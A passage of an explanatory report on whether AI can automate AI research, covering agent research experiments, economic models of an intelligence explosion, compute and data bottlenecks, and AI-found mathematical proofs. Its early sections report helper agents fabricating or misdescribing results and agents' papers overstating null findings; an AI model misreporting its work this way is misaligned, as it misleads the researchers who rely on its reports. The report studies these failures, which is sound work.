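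In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limits Fable's abilities in frontier AI R&D, which may partly explain its result. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

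### Write-ups that overstate the results

Epoch AI also found that claims in the models' write-ups went beyond what the experiments supported, which can happen even when every number in a paper is genuine. Kirgis and colleagues found no invented or hidden results in the finished papers. Helper agents made up or misdescribed results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. The papers' conclusions were still exaggerated. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tested a few signals inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signals existed.

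The same fault appeared in a much larger experiment. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents produced 936 studies on broad themes that people had chosen, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*. In a blind comparison, the agents' papers scored higher than recent human papers for rigour and for matching their claims to the evidence. But the agents often overstated null findings, treating the failure to find an effect as a discovery. AI reviewers that read only the text also missed flaws, including errors in the experimental code, that were exposed by running the code and data.

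An AI's cautious tone is therefore a poor guide to whether its research is sound. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a related problem with OpenAI's agents, whose work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. A single overstated result could waste many later experiments if other agents build on it before anyone notices.

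### Why the successes and failures are compatible

An agent with a good way to score its results can make up for a lot of poor judgement, because it can try 150 methods, most of them bad, and use the score to find the best. Without a score, it has to decide which results to believe and when to start again, and a bad decision on the first day can spoil the whole project. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study got regular verdicts from AI reviewers, but a verdict like "weak reject" is much less helpful than a number that rises or falls after each change.

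Even a good score is not enough if no sequence of small improvements leads to the answer. A model can do very well on TasteVal by tuning and combining known techniques. But Epoch AI's task seems to have needed a deeper idea, and thousands of dollars of experiments did not produce one.

The human work that AI is compared with also gets stronger as the tests become more open. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents competed with two people who had spent a week tuning old methods. Chen and colleagues compared their agents with human ideas that took at most eight hours each. Kirgis and colleagues held their agents to the standard of papers that had taken months, and Epoch AI's point of comparison was a method that people had already made work. An AI could outdo an expert's first week on a problem and still fall well short of the expert's work over a year. Some of AI's apparent decline on open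 questions may therefore come from the stronger human work it is measured against.

### Whether AI can learn research taste

Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another skill that AI at first lacks and then acquires, as it did with explaining jokes. It also argues that AI research seldom depends on sudden insight. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, fix what breaks and try again. Wen and colleagues question whether AI needs taste at all. They suggest that trying a diverse range of ideas might be enough if only the final results matter.

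Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, are less optimistic about what agents can add. They compare an agent to a robot that picks all the apples up to a certain height. A person and a robot may each have picked four apples, but only the person can still reach higher ones. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer explains that by March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work. Running an agent twice does not give two weeks' worth, however, because the second run can reach mostly the same improvements. Iyer concludes that taste remains the main bottleneck.

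The speed records for training NanoGPT, a small language model, fit this picture fairly well. In 2024 a human contributor introduced Muon, a new training technique that cut the time by 21%. Four records set between late 2025 and early 2026 are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person, for changes such as using a chip's memory more efficiently. METR (2026) considers the agents' contributions relatively shallow. In a later note, METR (2026) warned that reports of AI contributions are biased towards successes, so even these records may give too favourable an impression.

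Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' TasteVal submissions, and it found no newly invented component in any of them, or in any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known techniques, 20% tuned existing ones and 8% modified one. The tasks evidently did not call for invention, or did not leave time for it, so this result doesn't show whether AI is capable of it and doesn't support the apple-picking argument.

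The 936 agents had more freedom. Only 20% of their studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human papers. Some of this gap may be due to habit rather than inability. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, respectively. But devising a novel method for a given problem is still some way short of finding a good new problem.

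The apple-picking model is most convincing as a claim about one generation of AI. It explains why a thousand copies of a company's current AI can't substitute for a better one. It does not imply that the next generation will be limited to problems of the same difficulty, and results on Anthropic's training-speed task rose very quickly from one AI model to the next. Someone who accepts the apple-picking model can therefore also believe that AI will learn taste.

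The main disagreement is about whether strategic taste will improve as fast as tactical taste has. TasteVal does not measure how well models choose problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress may slow even on their own tasks if it comes to require novel ideas. Strategic taste may also be harder to train, because an experiment on a small model gives a result within hours, while it may take years to learn whether a research problem was worth choosing.

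AI reviewers could provide quicker feedback, and Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility of training agents on that feedback. The reviewers in their study reliably rejected the agents' papers, but both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

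## How better AI could speed up the making of the next AI

Even an AI with excellent research taste might not set off the intelligence explosion that Good expected, because improvements may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Economists have modeled these two effects in an equation, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 estimate its parameters.

### Research labour and the difficulty of new ideas

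The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain technological progress in whole economies. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, roughly how much useful AI work a company can get out of a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is research labour.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

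The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas are to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate unless the company adds researchers. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020, cited by Chan and colleagues) provides the best-known evidence that β is above 0. It found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labour just to keep improving at the same rate. In those fields the extra labour had to come from outside, through larger budgets and more trained people, whereas AI research makes a product that can itself do research.

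### When one improvement speeds up the next

Under full automation, AI does all the research, so the amount of research labour depends on the quality of the software. If a new technique halves the computing power an automated researcher needs, a company can run twice as many of them on the same chips. Chan and colleagues therefore make research labour (E) proportional to software quality (A).

Doubling A now has two opposite effects on the growth rate. The larger workforce multiplies it by 2^λ, and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. If r is exactly 1, software quality grows at a steady percentage rate. If r is below 1, growth slows down but does not stop.

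This ratio, r, measures the returns to research effort. If software quality has doubled twice for every doubling of research labour, r is 2. Evidence that ideas get harder to find shows that β is above 0, but it does not rule out an explosion, because r can still be above 1 if extra labour helps enough.

The link between A and E is less certain when software becomes more intelligent instead of cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers then rises in line with capability, but admit this is questionable. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Nobody knows whether a researcher twice as intelligent is worth two researchers or ten. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence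 Explosions*, treats models of this kind as something of a lower bound, because AI that can make itself cheaper can also work on becoming more intelligent when that helps more.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software progress alone takes to double training efficiency.

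| Doublings completed | Length of the latest doubling | Total time | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 2.3 times |
| 6 | 1.1 months | 15 months | 5.1 times |
| 9 | 0.5 months | 17 months | 11.4 times |

Progress passes ten times its starting pace during the ninth doubling, so Chan and colleagues put that point at about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Most of the speed-up comes late. After ten months, progress is only a little more than twice as fast as at the start, which an outsider could easily mistake for an ordinary good year.

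The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up, but the date also depends on how quickly it does, which is determined by the difference between λ and β. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ord puts the upper limit at 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, β would be about 0.72 and reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months.

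### How uncertain r is

The exponents in the example are averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide. For language models, the interval is 1.07 to 3.21. For the other two fields, the intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so an r below 1 is quite compatible with the data.

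Ho and Whitfill got these figures by using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research labour, which leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, a design feature that owes a lot to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried a method based on OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. On a logarithmic scale, software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year. Weighting the growth of staff and computing power by their shares of spending gives about 1.15 a year for research inputs, so r is just below 1.

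There are good reasons to think the true value is lower than papers estimate. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from extra chips. The transformer, for example, brings large gains when a company trains with a lot of computing power, but fairly small gains otherwise. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might have made much less progress.

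The estimates could also be too low. They mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better ways of using tools. The second method leaves out academic research, whose staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. Including it would lower the measured growth in inputs and so raise r. A very capable AI might also contribute things that no number of mediocre researchers could.

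Chan and colleagues note that even if r is above 1 today, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### The size of an automated workforce

Chan and colleagues also estimate how many automated researchers one company could run. They divide the number of tokens its chips can produce in a day by the number that corresponds to one day of a researcher's work:

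10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

The first figure is a rough estimate for OpenAI. The second is the average output of models on a test of AI R&D tasks, with runs of up to eight hours. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, Chan and colleagues estimate between 2 million and 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

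This calculation estimates capacity and is not a forecast. It assumes that all the computing power the company has for running models goes to research, with none left for customers, and that an expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems. If such an AI needed to reason a hundred times as long about each problem, the central estimate would fall to 200,000, still a very large research staff.

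The worked example leaves this workforce out, because it starts from the pace that today's mostly human staff achieve. With full automation, the pace could jump immediately, before the feedback loop had any effect. But today's pace also depends on a growing supply of chips, so it might slow if that supply stopped growing. The 17-month figure could therefore be too long or too short, even if r is right.

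### How strong the loop is now

No company has reached full automation, so r cannot tell us whether AI progress is feeding on itself today. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop in its present state. Better algorithms make a model more capable, a more capable model adds to the company's research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop, and progress keeps accelerating without extra outside inputs if:

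return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is a measure similar to r, but it counts computing power as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They put the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

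The remaining factor is how much research effort responds to capability, and the paper has almost no direct evidence on this. For the product to exceed 1, this factor must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point of capability must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

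The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported and spread it over those 16 points, which gives about 9% a point. They think even this is very likely too high. But it is an average over the whole period, and they expect that recent points have brought larger gains than early ones.

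This result is consistent with an r above 1. The 4.5 points from a doubling of algorithmic efficiency would double research effort at 15% a point, but raise it by only about half at 9%. Chan and colleagues assume a doubling because, under full automation, a company can run twice as many researchers when each needs half the computing power. Today people still do part of the work, and better software does not double their number. With r at 1.39, as in the worked example, research effort would have to rise by about 65% with each doubling of software quality, so the present loop, which raises it by about half, would still be too weak.

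*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the stage when AI does some research tasks and people still do the rest. In the model, a better AI does more research per unit of computing power and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one cannot make up for doing too little of another. If people have to do a tenth of the work and cannot do it any faster, even infinitely fast AI speeds up the whole by at most ten times. The feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI can therefore strengthen sharply as the last human tasks disappear, even if the AI's other abilities improve no faster than before.

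The 15% threshold is sensitive to the growth rates used to calculate it. Cunningham and colleagues used threefold growth a year, but Chan and colleagues' doubling time of 4.5 months implies more than sixfold. Using the higher figure, with research inputs still tripling, would lower the threshold to about 9%, almost exactly where Cunningham and colleagues put the current value. But inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR, two members of the Cunningham team described the calibration as "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

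A company might also cross the threshold without anyone noticing. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When this number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. Growth just above 1 looks much like ordinary progress, and a company with enough chips and staff can progress very quickly even below 1. Burtsev also shows that several companies can together be above the threshold even if none is above it alone, because each company's improvements help the others. A calibration based on Anthropic's staff could miss this.

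### Computing power for experiments

Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, and they need computer chips to do it. If more research labour can substitute for experiments, a company with millions of automated researchers can choose its experiments more carefully and run only a few. Otherwise, the researchers will spend most of their time waiting for results.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how well computing power and research labour substitute for each other. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024, and a stronger shift from staff to chips indicates a higher σ. Labour and computing power are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below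 1, in which case a shortage of chips eventually stops extra labour from helping.

Whitfill and Wu's two versions of the model gave opposite answers. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so labour and chips were good substitutes. In the other, they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, which take more computing power as those models grow, and σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

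Neither result deserves much confidence. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked data on computing power for research, so they assumed that it was always one third of the computing power for training. This assumption especially weakens the version with large experiments, because it practically fixes in advance how many of them each company could run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

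Whitfill and Wu find that if labour and computing power are complements, a software-only explosion requires new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have caused an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Ho and Whitfill examine a case between complements and substitutes, where labour always helps but computing power accounts for two thirds of the effect of research inputs. In this case, holding the number of chips fixed cuts r to a third of its estimated value, which brings all their central estimates below 1.

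Josephson offers some support for the pessimistic version in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reporting that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. More efficient software lets researchers run experiments with less computing power, but this doesn't help if the models they need to study grow as fast as efficiency improves.

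However, researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. A company short of chips would also have reason to look for algorithms that work well at small scale, as academic laboratories do now. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past research may have favoured large-scale methods because computing power was growing.

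Acceleration could also be large even if a shortage of chips stopped it from lasting. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson works through a case in which labour and experiments are moderately complementary. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI then makes software progress only about 30 times faster, so a year of progress would take about 12 days. A bottleneck that economists would call severe could therefore still permit an intelligence explosion as this report uses the term, provided that labour and experiments are not close to perfect complements.

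### Data

The supply of internet text for training models is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028, according to a projection that Chan and colleagues cite. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. One researcher cited by Cunningham and colleagues has argued that most of what looks like progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If so, automated researchers can't improve models by reasoning alone.

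In mathematics and programming, AI companies already get around this shortage with reinforcement learning, because software can check a model's attempts. AI R&D suits this method fairly well, since many of its results can be measured quickly. Agents could also build tasks for training later models, but companies can probably gain only once from filtering existing text more carefully.

The method works less well where feedback is slow, noisy or expensive. In biology, for instance, checking a model's answer may mean waiting for a real experiment. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make progress uneven than to stop AI from getting better at AI R&D.

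### Work that cannot be done in parallel

The equation for progress has no limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once, so it implies that enough of them could improve software a thousandfold in five minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory. Its productivity will not double in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers work on it, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

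Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, sees two obstacles of this kind in AI research. Some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips only allow more experiments to run at the same time. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. They can't try every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models.

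He therefore adds another ingredient to the usual model, "parallelization technology", which covers anything that helps more researchers work usefully at the same time. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, and software that coordinates teams of agents is another. The outcome depends on how fast it improves:

- If it keeps up with the growing number of researchers, the usual result holds, and an r above 1 leads to an explosion.
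- If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology they are working on, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

Copies of an AI are in some ways much easier to coordinate than people. They can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without any training period. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But identical researchers tend to have the same ideas, as the agents in the weak-to-strong study did until people gave them different starting points. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers eventually to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

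The evidence so far is thin. METR measured an agent's progress on the NanoGPT training task as spending rose, and Cunningham and colleagues report that it roughly levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. People's progress continued for longer as spending on their labour increased. But the agent's results came from a single run, and its progress may have levelled off because it ran out of ideas rather than because the work was hard to divide. Trammell proposes giving the same problem to increasingly large groups of agents for a fixed period, to see when extra agents stop helping.

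### Training runs and the time between rounds

Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the worked example, every doubling from the third onwards is shorter than that, and the ninth takes about two weeks, so a company could not train a new model from scratch for each doubling. It could instead make its existing model cheaper to run or keep improving it with further training. More efficient methods would also shorten training runs. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much these workarounds can help.

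Ord calls this delay, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite. Chan and colleagues' equation has no generation time, because improvements take effect continuously. If their example runs for another two months, software quality doubles infinitely many more times and becomes infinite about 19 months after the start. They acknowledge that the model breaks down at this point.

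If each generation of AI takes at least some minimum time to make, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, because any period contains a finite number of generations and each adds a finite improvement. Infinite growth requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. In reality, making a new generation of chips takes some minimum time that faster thinking can't remove.

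But even with a minimum generation time, an intelligence explosion could still fit years of progress into months. If each round took a month and doubled software quality, a year would bring 12 doublings, which would take four and a half years at today's pace. Burtsev also concludes that the length of a development cycle limits the speed of progress. When a company has ample research capacity and a reproduction number of 1.5, a small gain can grow by at most half in each cycle, and only a shorter cycle can make it grow faster.

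Ord thinks growth could plausibly go through several phases. It would first speed up as AI takes over the work and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would continue at a fast but steady percentage rate, then level off as the technology nears some ceiling. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) likewise expect obstacles to bend growth into an S-shaped curve well before it becomes infinite, but they don't know when. Ord suggests that regulators could require companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

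### Gains confined to narrow skills

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration does not depend on the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy, so AI's skill at AI R&D could accelerate even if those abilities did not. AI might improve greatly at programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but only modestly at messier work.

Common measures of progress could hide this. Ord points out that METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, could in principle become infinite. That would only show that the AI never failed at the fairly narrow kinds of computer work in the test, and it might still be bad at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

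The feedback loop can also weaken if AI is good at only some parts of AI R&D. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls from 100 to 50.5, so efficiency slightly less than doubles, and further work on the cheaper process would save almost nothing. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the code that controls the chips already uses half of their capacity, no researcher can improve it more than twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a time and then slows until AI learns to improve the parts limiting progress.

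A spurt could still last long enough to remove the limits that would otherwise end it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while working to raise its benchmark scores, discovers an algorithm for learning new skills from very little data. It could then acquire many of the broad abilities it lacked.

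## Mathematics, where results can be checked by machine

Software can check AI's work more easily and reliably in mathematics than in any other field. A program can verify a finished proof step by step, however strange the argument is. During 2026, AI systems went from settling minor open questions to proving the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. But people posed nearly all the problems that AI solved, and they are still trying to understand many of the proofs.

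### Proposing and checking

The basic method is simple. A language model proposes many candidate answers, a program rejects the bad ones, and the successes guide the next round. Multiplying two complex numbers makes a good small example. The product of a + bi and c + di, where i² = −1, is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i. Working this out the obvious way takes four ordinary multiplications. A search for a cheaper way might go through one cycle like this:

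1. The model proposes three short programs. Program A uses the obvious method. Program B calculates only ac and bd, and gives ac + bd as the second part of the answer. Program C calculates ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), then subtracts the first two from the third, which leaves ad + bc.
2. A scoring program tries all three on (1 + 2i)(3 + 4i), which is −5 + 10i. Program B returns −5 + 11i, so the scoring program rejects it. The other two are right, A with four multiplications and C with three.
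3. The system puts program C and its score into the model's next prompt and asks for something better.

The scoring program can show that three multiplications are enough, but showing that two are too few requires a proof that no two-multiplication method exists. Failed rounds can't establish this, however many there are, because the next one might succeed.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, was an early system of this kind. Its language model writes large numbers of solutions as code, and the system keeps the best 10% and repeats the process tens of thousands of times, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). One of its discoveries was for a larger version of the example above, multiplying two 4-by-4 grids of numbers. A method from the late 1960s needs 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 when the grids contain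 complex numbers, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*.

Mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several fields. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, noted that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results. But few experts could have worked in so many areas.

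Many mathematical questions have no score, because a proof is either right or wrong. A proof checker such as Lean takes the place of the scoring program. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a model would write the numbers as 2m and 2n and show that their sum is 2(m + n). If it left out a step, Lean would report an error, and the model could try again. Lean's kernel, a small piece of code, checks every step against basic logical axioms.

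Accepted proofs can also serve as training data. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system by reinforcement learning on about 80 million mathematical statements. For a hard problem, AlphaProof generates millions of similar ones and trains on those. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, it solved three of the six problems, and a separate Google DeepMind system for geometry solved a fourth.

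### From contest problems to open ones

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there only meant he did not know of a solution. A proof checker would not have caught this mistake, because it tests whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new.

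Seven months later, AI really was solving Erdős problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems on its own and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic agent that alternated between writing a proof and checking it with Lean could solve the same Erdős problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Much of the success therefore came from combining a capable model with this simple cycle.

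AI has also made checking much easier. Running Lean takes little effort, but somebody first has to translate the mathematics into Lean's language. In August 2025 the mathematician Floris van Doorn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that translating one page of a textbook took several days or even weeks. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that by September 2026 Claude had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines in 11 days, working largely on its own.

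### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros are closely tied to how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. Just over three months later, Anthropic had a proof of the hypothesis.

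Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Alpöge directed the search towards particular approaches, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", in a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions.

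Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper, so nobody could check it by reading it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof a day later. Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, already contained the exact statement of the hypothesis, and number theorists had examined it there. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved this statement and not an easier one. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers accepted the result.

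Using several checkers matters because Lean, like any software, has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Without that check, a proof could in principle assume what it is supposed to prove.

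### Two problems from physics

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI had already solved another in September, the question of whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours found a case in which it does, even though the force acting on the fluid is also smooth.

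OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean version, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that they do not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the result holds, but a mathematician who studies the paper may be studying an argument that Lean did not check.

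The next result, on 26 October, concerned Yang–Mills theory, the framework physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force and other forces. Its predictions agree extremely well with experiments, but nobody had shown that the quantum theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. An unreleased OpenAI model proved that it is in the "pure" case, which leaves out matter particles such as quarks. The prize problem also requires a proof of the mass gap, meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. That part was still unproved in late November.

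OpenAI's model wrote a proof of 1,147 pages and a Lean version of around a million lines. Five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version corresponded to the problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They said they did not claim to fully understand the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

Peter Woit, a long-standing critic of hype in physics, denies that this is half of the prize problem. Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* cites the official description, which excludes "weak existence" as a solution unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. Roughly, a proof of weak existence shows that a series of approximations has at least one limit, but not that there is only one or what it is like. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* notes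 that OpenAI's own paper acknowledges it does not prove the limit is unique. The objection is about whether the theorem is the one the prize asks for, which Lean cannot check, and not about whether the theorem is true.

### The dispute over credit

The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If Witten is right, the AI mainly did a huge amount of difficult work using an approach that a person had already developed.

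In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee of physicists complained that OpenAI's proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. OpenAI had said it would seek no academic credit for its models' discoveries. It left crediting earlier researchers to the expert groups that explain the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

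A weakness of this arrangement is that the experts have to work out afterwards which papers an idea came from, using a text they don't fully understand, whereas a human author usually knows. Outsiders could not help at first, because the committee kept the 1,147 pages private for about a month. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on publishing its results called for the pages to be released immediately, and the committee eventually agreed to release them. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit wrote that he saw in the pages few of the new ideas that the field needs.

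### Results about the limits of computing

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the input. The 3SUM problem, for instance, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. A related problem, finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, takes about n³ steps for n points. For decades nobody could lower either exponent, and researchers adopted the hypothesis that it was impossible.

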